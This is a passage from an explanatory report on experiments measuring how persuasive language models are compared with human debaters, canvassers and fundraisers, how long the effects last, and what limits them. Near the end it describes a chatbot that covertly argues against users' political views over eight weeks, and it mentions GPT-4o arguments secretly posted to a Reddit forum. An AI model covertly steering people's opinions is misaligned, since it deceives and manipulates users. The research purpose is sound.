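In most of these studies, the human persuaders gained nothing by succeeding. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), they earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and the 888 people who took it earned money for correct answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 354 chatted with another participant. For each question, the computer assigned the persuader either the right answer or the wrong one to argue for.

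Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9 per cent of the time, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 10.6). Some would have chosen that answer anyway, so a comparison with people who worked alone is more informative. People who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Relative to them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

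Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first quiz question and fell by about 1 point with each later question, which leaves roughly 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start.

The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. After such an experience, people's overall agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent, while the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount an unreliable AI. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the pattern well and suggests that part of the early lead depended on trust that people had not yet had reason to withdraw. People soon get a reason in a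 quiz where half of the advice is wrong, but they may not get one on political questions, where they cannot look up the right answer.

In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, quiz takers agreed with the model 62.6 per cent of the time, against 59.3 per cent for the first study's human persuaders on the same types of question. The difference was not significant. Whether AI was more persuasive than people therefore depended on which model was tested, as well as on which people it was compared with.

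Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote only 14. Word count seemed to explain much of Claude's lead when the researchers analyzed it alone, but not when they analyzed several features of the language together. In that analysis, only Claude's more frequent use of words such as "completely" and "totally" still explained part of the lead, and it accounted for only about 1.4 percentage points. The human persuaders were ordinary survey workers, so the experiment did not test Claude against skilled ones.

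### Debaters, canvassers and cash prizes

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on political opinion, all six used the information prompt that had worked best in 2025.

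The persuaders argued for ten British policies, each worded to include its main drawback. One was to allow more immigrants, even if it strains public services. The platform matched participants live with an AI or a human, without telling them which. The conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers offered prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 to the four most persuasive people in each of the skilled groups. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone who matched the AI would have earned the full £15, but the tournament winners averaged about £8 and the debaters about £8.50.

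The tournament had four rounds over three weeks and 9,475 conversations, so the winners had plenty of practice. The debaters voted for the policies they expected to argue best, and had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time and five practice conversations each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and saw the policies a week in advance.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead (pp) |
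|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

AI's effect was about 13 percentage points, and even the debaters achieved only around two-thirds of that before coaching. Skill clearly made a difference, since the tournament winners were about one and a half times as persuasive as ordinary workers. Years of professional canvassing seem to have added nothing beyond that, perhaps because canvassers learn by talking rather than typing.

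An average can hide a few outstanding people, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, which was 4 pp below the AI's. The researchers had adjusted extreme scores towards the group average, because a person with about 20 conversations can score very well by luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance. A rare person who can match the AI may exist, but the researchers put the chance that a new recruit would do so below 0.1 per cent for every group.

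AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its lead also varied with people's prior beliefs. AI was still ahead when the researchers allowed for unequal dropout between the groups.

### What coaching changed

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

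In response, the debaters wrote 19 per cent longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp over their own earlier results (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance.

Most of the debaters had developed their style over years of competition, and eight hours is a short time to change it. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to hope for more, since people have become better at board games by studying AI that outplays them. But a debater who sees a 300-word reply full of statistics still has to type one, whereas a board-game player can copy a good move exactly.

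### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To find out how much this difference in speed and length mattered, the researchers added a constrained AI to the second experiment. It took about 92 seconds to respond and wrote about 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day so that the average would come out right by the end:

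next target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose the target is 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 over the first half of the conversations. The formula gives (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, so the researchers would ask for 41 words from then on.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unconstrained one (2.8 to 5.5). Because participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, this is strong evidence that throughput causes most or all of AI's lead over the best humans in the study.

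The constrained AI and the coached debaters tied, but the AI had more chances to argue because people stayed with it for 6.4 turns, compared with only 4.7 for the debaters. The AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the reported gains from coaching imply that the debaters made fewer than five. The debaters matched the AI with far fewer facts, which suggests that each thing they wrote was, if anything, more persuasive than what the AI wrote.

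The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of claims goes with a similar gain. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, raised the effect by 4.2 pp, or roughly 2.6 pp per doubling. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and humans no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness.

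The constraint changed the number of facts and also how people experienced the conversation. They rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, both by about 12 points. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 or 7 points. Some of the lost persuasion may have come from the chat being slower and less pleasant.

Other evidence suggests that adding facts does not always make chatbots more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave chatbots either a plain instruction to persuade or the same information prompt that Hackenburg's team used. Averaged over all models, the information prompt worked no better than the plain instruction. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 pp on their measure. Conversations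 with more sources and numbers did not change people's views more than those with fewer.

That last result is only a correlation, and a sceptical listener may prompt a chatbot to cite more sources. The plain chatbots may also have offered plenty of information, since a typical chatbot in the second of the two experiments wrote 757 words per conversation. The comparison with the slowed-down AI is better evidence that volume matters, because it used random assignment. It is still unclear whether the effect comes from facts, variety of arguments or simply fluency.

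### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to persuade people to donate money. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose staff had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 points. An earlier version of the paper reported increases of 17.2 and 6.4 points, with an interval of about 0 to 12.8 for the canvassers. The exact ratio is much less certain than the fact that AI did better.

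The researchers had told the AI to use one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques they were asked about, including appealing to emotion and helping people plan to act. They also found it more empathetic. These ratings may partly reflect a good overall impression, because people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it higher.

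Even so, the result makes it less likely that AI led only because the earlier debates were about policy, where facts are especially useful. This experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it is unclear whether throughput also explains the lead in donations. The stakes were also small, and people may treat a £1 bonus they have just received differently from their own savings.

### Does a lead from volume count as superhuman?

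If persuasion means changing what the listener thinks, AI's lead counts even if it comes from speed. A chess program examines far more positions than any grandmaster could, and people still call it the stronger player. Software will always have this speed, and a campaign that uses AI in a chat has no reason to slow it down to 51 words every 92 seconds. The coaching experiment showed that training could not make the debaters as fast.

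The case against calling AI superhuman at persuasion is that the experiments found expert skill delivered very quickly, not arguments too clever for any human to have thought of. At human speed, the models were only about as good as coached debaters, though that is a remarkable level of skill for software.

The lead may also depend on the medium. If it comes from the volume of information AI delivers, it should shrink in spoken conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly speak at around 150, so a human could deliver several times as much information aloud. An AI would have to slow down, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say.

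Even in text, the experiment's rules limited human speed. Besides the ban on pasting, persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. Without these rules, a debater with a library of well-researched paragraphs could have sent 300 words almost at once. An experiment that allowed this would be a good test of the volume explanation. If such debaters caught up, AI's lead would look more like an advantage in preparation and typing than in persuasion.

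On balance, the 2026 models meet a practical definition of superhuman persuasion, because they do better than experts at the same task in the same medium, but they don't meet a definition that requires better arguments. This difference matters for whether persuasiveness will keep rising, because a 294-word reply already takes more than a minute to read, and doubling its length again would soon exhaust most people's patience. Further gains in a short chat would probably have to come from choosing better arguments, where the models have not yet shown a lead.

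The experiments tested only typed conversation between strangers, so AI's lead may not hold face to face or against a trusted friend. The researchers note, however, that other studies have found only small benefits from video over text, and none from adding skilled listening to video conversations. Participants were also paid, and few people would spend 14 minutes talking to a political chatbot without being paid. Payment probably raised the effects of both AI and humans, but it may have helped AI more if unpaid readers would have skipped its long replies.

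### Are newer models more persuasive?

The 2026 experiments changed the human opponents as well as the models, so AI's lead over experts does not show that its persuasiveness is still rising. AI's effect in 2026 was about 13 pp, no larger than the 15.5 pp that GPT-4.5 reached with the information prompt in 2025, although the 2026 models made many more claims per conversation. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the policies differed and wording each one with its drawback may have made people harder to persuade, but they do not suggest a large increase.

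Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, which would put it ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.1. This is one comparison between two models from the same company, and they may differ in size, training and how they respond to the prompt.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on 12,988 people recruited through Prolific. In November they tested Grok 4 again, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, on another 6,157. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their figures can't be compared with changes in an average rating.

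In August, chatbots moved that share by 20.3 pp on immigration, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds moved it by 13.5 pp. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved it by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for a video in an earlier study. The same team had previously found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements. The team concludes that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive.

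The comparison with advertisements supports this only indirectly, because the older model and the newer ones were tested on different participants. The two rounds of 2025 also differed, since each chatbot argued one side of the issue to everyone in the first and argued against whatever the person already believed in the second. The raw effects were smaller in November, but this difference in design means they can't be used to compare how persuasive the models were.

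But Grok 4 was in both rounds, so it can serve as a baseline. The following table, which is not in the paper, shows each other model's lead over Grok 4, averaged over the two topics.

| Company | Model in August | Lead over Grok 4 (pp) | Model in November | Lead over Grok 4 (pp) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −0.4 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |
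| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | Gemini 3 | 3.1 |

All three companies' newer models gained on Grok 4, by about 3 pp on average. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that newer models persuade better than older ones, but it is weak. Each gain has a margin of error of 3 or 4 pp, and all three depend on the same results for Grok 4, so an unusually poor result for Grok 4 in November would have inflated all three gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a lighter model than Google's best at the time, so that comparison partly reflects model size.

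A model's developer mattered at least as much as its release date. Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by nearly as much as the newer GPT-5 did. The choice of prompt could reverse the order, since GPT-5 with the plain prompt was as persuasive as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the information prompt. Every model in the 2026 contest with experts used the information prompt in the opinion experiments, so if GPT-5.4 reacts to it as GPT-5 did, the results understate how persuasive that model can be.

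These results favour a modest rise in persuasiveness between early 2025 and 2026 over a plateau, but they also fit no rise. A clear answer would require testing old and new models side by side, on the same people and policies, with the best prompt for each.

### The order of arrival

Altman predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. The first experiment to pit language models against elite debaters began in October 2025, and its results came out in June 2026. AI had overtaken experts in typed chat by the time of that experiment, but it may have done so earlier, before anyone tested it. In the spring of 2025, GPT-4.5's persuasive effect was already well above what the coached debaters later achieved, though on different policies.

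Other AI abilities also improved quickly in this period. Chen and colleagues list some of the gains between June 2024 and December 2025. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1 to 41 per cent, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real software problems, rose from 32 to 65 per cent. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human professional almost five hours. By the end of 2026, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

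AI overtook expert persuaders in typed conversation at about the time it was reaching or passing expert level in parts of mathematics and programming. If Altman meant that AI would surpass people at persuasion before any other major skill, this record offers little support for that claim.

His prediction compared persuasion with general intelligence, and so far he has been right about the order. AI has beaten experts at persuasion in one medium, but nobody has shown that it is better than people across the whole range of intellectual work. Whether the gap will be long enough to count as "well before" is still open, because that depends on when superhuman general intelligence arrives.

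The prediction also holds only in a modest sense of "superhuman". An average shift of 13 points, or an extra 21 pence for charity, falls far short of OpenAI's 2023 standard of convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests. In this stronger sense, AI has reached neither superhuman persuasion nor superhuman general intelligence, and the experiments are not evidence that persuasion will come first.

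## Is there a ceiling on how far opinion can move?

AI moved opinion by about 13 percentage points in the 2026 experiments, no further than the most persuasive combinations had moved it in 2025. If future models also stop near that figure, the limit may come from the opinion scale or the audience rather than the models.

### Room on the scale

Someone who rates a policy at 80 out of 100 can rise by only 20 points, however good the argument. Averages have the same limit. If a control group averages 50, the largest possible effect is 50 pp, and a persuader who achieves 14 pp has used 28 per cent of the room:

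share of room used = persuasive effect ÷ (100 − control group's average)

| Control group's average | Room (pp) | Share of room that 14 pp uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 70 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 28% |
| 70 | 30 | 47% |
| 80 | 20 | 70% |

When average support for a policy starts near 50, the scale leaves plenty of room for further gains. The overall 2025 line rises 1.59 pp with each tenfold increase in computation, so gaining the remaining 36 pp would take more than 22 further tenfold increases. But the average is also 50 if half of the participants start at 95 and the other half at 5, and then nearly all the room is among firm opponents.

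In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. To see how much this could explain, suppose the two groups started at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale. They would have 70 and 30 points of room, and AI's lead would be about 12 per cent of that room in both groups.

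Limited room to move on the opinion scale is probably only part of the explanation. AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp, compared with 7.0 pp among those who knew less), and knowing more does not in itself put someone closer to the end of the scale. People who already agree with a policy, or know a lot about it, may have heard many of the arguments before.

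Opponents have the most room to move, and many changed sides. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. The 48 per cent overstates AI's effect, because people answer the same question slightly differently each time and some opponents would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion. The difference of 16.5 percentage points between AI and humans (12.9 to 20.1) is more reliable, since this drift should affect both groups equally.

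In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training moved people who initially disagreed by 26.5 percentage points. The average for such people across all conditions was 15.2 points. The higher estimate is imprecise because it comes from only part of a set of 500 conversations, but it makes it unlikely that opponents had already reached their limit at around 15 points.

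### Why the choice of issue matters

Researchers look for policies with middling support because a popular policy would make good and mediocre persuaders look alike. If the control group's average support were 92 out of 100, no model could raise it by more than 8 percentage points, and a curve of persuasiveness against model size would flatten just below that limit. Choosing moderate issues avoids this problem, but it also means the published effects come from issues where opinion has more room to move.

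Even among moderate issues, the effects vary widely. In the 2024 message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average effect of 5.77 pp, with a standard deviation of 2.32 pp between issues. If the effects follow a bell curve, a typical model would move opinion by about 1 pp on some issues and 10 pp on others. The messages had relatively little effect on views of affirmative action and much more on views of veterans' healthcare. The researchers suggest that people are more open to persuasion on less prominent issues.

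The benefit of a larger model also varied between issues, averaging 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters with a standard deviation of about 2 pp. On these figures, larger models would be no more persuasive than small ones on roughly one issue in 14. An experiment that used only one of those issues would show a plateau, even if the same models would show steady gains on most others.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these differences may be smaller than they look. Doubling a model's size might add 1 percentage point on an issue where messages already work well and 0.5 points where they work poorly, but both gains could be the same proportion of the average effect on their issue. In that case, larger models would have the same relative advantage on every issue, and resistance to persuasion on an issue would lower the effects of models of all sizes by the same proportion.

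### Ranks that run out at 100

Some tests measure persuasiveness by rank, which creates a different kind of ceiling. OpenAI (2024) reported one such test in the system card (safety testing report) for its o1 model. The test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Human raters compared the models' arguments with replies written by people, and a model's percentile was roughly the chance that a rater would find its argument more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one.

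GPT-3.5 ranked at the 38th percentile for persuasiveness and o1 in the high 80s, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. OpenAI placed GPT-4o and the o1 models around the 80th to 90th percentile and defined clearly superhuman performance as the 95th. Later models therefore have little room to show improvement on this scale.

Suppose the persuasiveness of human replies follows a bell curve, and each new model improves on the last by one standard deviation of that curve.

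| Model's advantage over the average human reply (standard deviations) | Percentile | Gain in percentile points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50.0 | |
| 1 | 84.1 | 34.1 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 2.1 |

The models improve by the same amount each time, but their percentile ranks level off. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a case near the top of this range, in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on the forum itself. The model reached the 98th percentile of real users there, compared with about the 78th in OpenAI's test. That difference is about 1.3 standard deviations on a bell curve, and another 1.3 would add less than 2 percentile points.

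A rank also doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. If most replies on a forum change nobody's mind, a model could beat 99 per cent of them with a very small effect. Ranks are useful for finding out when AI overtakes a particular group of people, but they are a poor way to tell whether its persuasiveness has stopped rising.

### Why people resist

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first take in a message, which he called reception, and then give way to it, which he called yielding:

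chance of a change of mind = chance of reception × chance of yielding after reception

The same trait can help with one step and hinder the other. People who follow politics closely are more likely to notice a message, but they know more counterarguments. McGuire also developed inoculation theory, in which people who have refuted a weak attack on a belief become better at resisting a stronger one.

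The political scientist John Zaller extended the two steps to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people receive arguments, accept those that do not clash with their existing loyalties, and store them as "considerations". When surveyed, they sample whatever considerations come to mind and answer according to the balance between them, rather than looking up a fixed answer.

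Zaller's model can produce diminishing returns without any fixed limit on how far a person will move. Suppose someone has ten considerations in mind about a policy, four of them favourable, and rates it 40 out of 100. A chatbot adds five favourable ones and the person accepts them all, so nine out of 15 are now favourable and the rating rises to 60. Five more raise it to 70, and another five to 76. The gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 6, even though each set of arguments is equally convincing. This example is simplified, but a similar pattern appeared in the 2026 experiments, where each doubling of the number of claims went with roughly the same gain.

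Paid experiments measure acceptance and largely remove the reception step, because participants have agreed to read what the chatbot writes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, counted both steps when comparing the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. A plateau in these experiments would therefore be a limit on acceptance, and a campaign could meet a much lower limit on reception.

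Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) cite Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber as a reason to expect "hard psychological limits" on persuasion. Mercier and Sperber argue that people are good at judging other people's arguments and reject those that are weak or come from a source they distrust. If so, there should be a limit on what bad arguments can achieve, but a persuader with better arguments could still go further.

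Participants in the 2026 experiments were not very good at judging accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These are correlations from short chats with strangers, and people may be more careful when a mistake would have consequences for them. Still, the results give little sign that people reject inaccurate claims consistently enough to put a hard limit on persuasion.

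Being suspicious of a model can protect people from persuasion better than checking its facts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in opinion by 48 per cent (37 to 60). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

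The exact percentage is uncertain because Orchinik and Rand had no control group without a persuasive conversation. The models mostly argued against each person's starting opinion, so part of the change would have come from unusually high or low first answers drifting back towards the middle. A warning cannot prevent that drift, so it may have blocked more than half of the actual persuasion. On the other hand, people who had just read the warning may have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their mind.

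Either way, the experiment shows that the audience's limit is not fixed, since the same models had much less effect on people who had read a few sentences of warning. If the public grows warier as AI becomes more persuasive, measured effects could level off or fall while the models continue to improve. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall, so people can apparently become more guarded about political persuasion without rejecting the technology.

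### What advertisements and canvassers achieve

Decades of research on election campaigns seem to point to a very low ceiling. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election in 59 experiments on 34,000 people over 29 weeks, with a car insurance advertisement as the control. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero.

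Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on some people or from some advertisements. Attack and promotional advertisements worked about equally well, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. The largest positive result in any week was 0.43 points, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*. An experiment with only 1,000 or 2,000 people can produce a result that large mostly by chance.

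Each experiment measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that had already broadcast hundreds of thousands. Viewers may have been close to saturation. If they were, advertisements should have worked less well in battleground states, where people see far more of them. Coppock and colleagues found no significant difference and suggest that earlier exposure may matter little. But their estimate of the effect on voting intentions was 1.7 percentage points lower in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0. With an average effect of only 0.7 points, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out saturation.

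Randomised trials in real elections have also found little or no persuasion. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found a very small effect on the Democratic vote share. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman calculated from the earlier experiments that contact in the last two months before an election persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

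The shortness of campaign messages cannot fully explain these small effects, because canvassers have conversations with people. Even with the new studies included, canvassing and phone calls in the last two months before an election moved votes by only 0.58 percentage points (−0.50 to 1.66). Messages failing to reach voters cannot fully explain the effects either, since the canvassers in the new studies spoke to voters face to face. Most of those voters had received no other persuasive visit, so they were not tired of canvassers.

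But in another kind of election, Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same canvassing organisation's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points. This is close to the effect of AI on policy opinions in 2026, but the estimate comes from a single experiment, and the true effect could have been anywhere from about 3 to 20 points. Across studies of ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a policy, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0).

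Kalla and Broockman explain the contrast by the information voters already have. In a general election, most people can decide whom to support from the party label, and by the final weeks they have absorbed the arguments they care to remember. Candidates in a primary share a party label, so new information can matter more. The 2016 Ohio Senate race fits this account. Canvassing in late August raised support for the Democrat, but the same programme had no detectable effect closer to the election.

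These findings show that one more message or visit adds almost nothing when people have a strong cue and have already heard both sides. They are therefore poor evidence for a universal limit on how far opinion can move. The type of decision can matter more than the medium. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a campaign video of less than a minute raised the share of people who took its side on an immigration question by 13.5 percentage points, about 19 times the effect of a presidential advertisement on voting intentions. The chatbots raised it by more, so the video had not reached that audience's limit.

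Talking with AI also seems to change people's views of candidates more than advertising does, though less than it changes their views on policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that in American trials by Lin and colleagues, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. An advertisement moves a candidate's rating by about a third as much, while leading models moved opinion on British policies by 9 to 12 percentage points in 2025.

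### How large an experiment would have to be

To find out whether the models themselves are reaching a plateau, researchers have to detect small differences between them. Suppose they compare two models, one with ten times as much pretraining computation as the other. On a log-linear curve with the 2025 slope, the larger model should be about 1.6 pp more persuasive, while on a saturated curve the difference would be close to zero. The number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference is:

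people per model ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 20 points, which assumes that researchers adjust for starting opinions, detecting a difference of 1.6 pp requires about 2,450 people per model. Detecting a difference half that size requires four times as many, or about 9,800 per model.

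Even this would only show whether the larger model is better. To tell whether the gains are shrinking, researchers need at least three models, so that they can compare one gain with the next. Suppose the first tenfold increase adds 1.6 pp and the second adds 0.8 pp. The gain has shrunk by 0.8 pp, but the estimate of that change includes the random error from all three models and counts the middle model's error twice. Detecting the change would take about 29,400 people per model, or 88,000 in all, more than the 76,977 participations in the three 2025 experiments combined.

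Recruiting more people also does not average out differences between models that are unrelated to size. In the 2024 message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the persuasiveness of models of the same size varied with a standard deviation of about 1 pp (0.1 to 1.8). Two such models would typically differ by around 1.4 pp, nearly as much as the gain from a tenfold increase in computation. The differences are probably larger at the frontier, where developers' post-training varies more. A test that mixes developers would therefore need several models at each size.

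No published experiment comes close to this above the scale of GPT-4o, so the lack of a clear gain among the largest models is weak evidence of saturation. There is much better evidence that audiences limit how far opinion can move, but the limit depends on the question and the setting. It is close to zero for one more contact with a voter late in a general election, and nobody has yet found it for policies with middling support.

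## 2024 to 2026: effects over time, on action, and by agents

Almost every effect so far was measured by a survey question asked within minutes of a single message or conversation. Outside the laboratory, persuaders usually want an opinion to last until polling day, or want people to sign, give or buy something. They can also approach the same person more than once.

### How much of the effect lasts

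Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found an unusually lasting effect. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence in a three-round conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by an average of 20 per cent and was still about as low two months later.

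Changes in policy opinions fade much faster. A month after the first of the 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the contests between AI and expert persuaders, also followed up with their participants. Five to ten months after their conversations (median ten), 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the policies again. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

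| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) | 95% interval for the later effect (pp) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people gave away.

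Most of the persuasive effect apparently disappears within weeks, but the loss then seems to slow, and a small part remains. In the 2025 experiment, 60 per cent of the effect was lost in the first month. If people kept losing 60 per cent of the remainder every month, about 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months. The 2026 follow-up found 14 per cent. The two experiments used different models and policies, and the true share could be from about 3 to 26 per cent, but even 3 per cent is far more than a constant rate of loss would leave.

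That small part is useful evidence about the original experiments, because people who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues had also considered whether AI's long, fast replies leave people no time to think of counterarguments, which should make the resulting opinions fade sooner. They saw no sign of this, since the share of the effect that remained was at least as large for AI as for humans.

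It is unclear why changes in beliefs about conspiracies last longer than changes in opinions about policy. Someone who learns that a particular piece of evidence is wrong may remember it, whereas someone who has heard a good case for higher immigration will soon hear the case against it from the news or from friends. GPT-4 Turbo also responded to each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy, which may have made the change last longer. A proper comparison would use the same model and track both kinds of belief over the same period.

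Fading also reduces the value of a better model. If the 1.59 pp gain from a tenfold increase in computation fades as fast as the rest of the effect, only about 0.2 pp will remain after ten months.

### Many small pushes

An assistant that people use every day, like the companions Barnes imagined in 2021, could make up for weak or short-lived effects through repetition, and users might not notice. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An assistant with a hidden political aim is closer to manipulating its users.

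Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly gave each person one of three things:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks;
- an ordinary chatbot;
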